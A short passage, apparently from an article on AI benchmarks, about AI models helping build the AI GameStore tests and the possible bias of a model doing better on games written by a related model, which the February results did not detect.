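AI models also help make these tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the AI GameStore games and Gemini 2.5 Flash helped choose them, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were among the models tested. A model might find it easier to understand a game written by a related model. The February results show no sign of this, since the leading models' scores were statistically indistinguishable, but they all scored so low that a small advantage would have been hard to detect.
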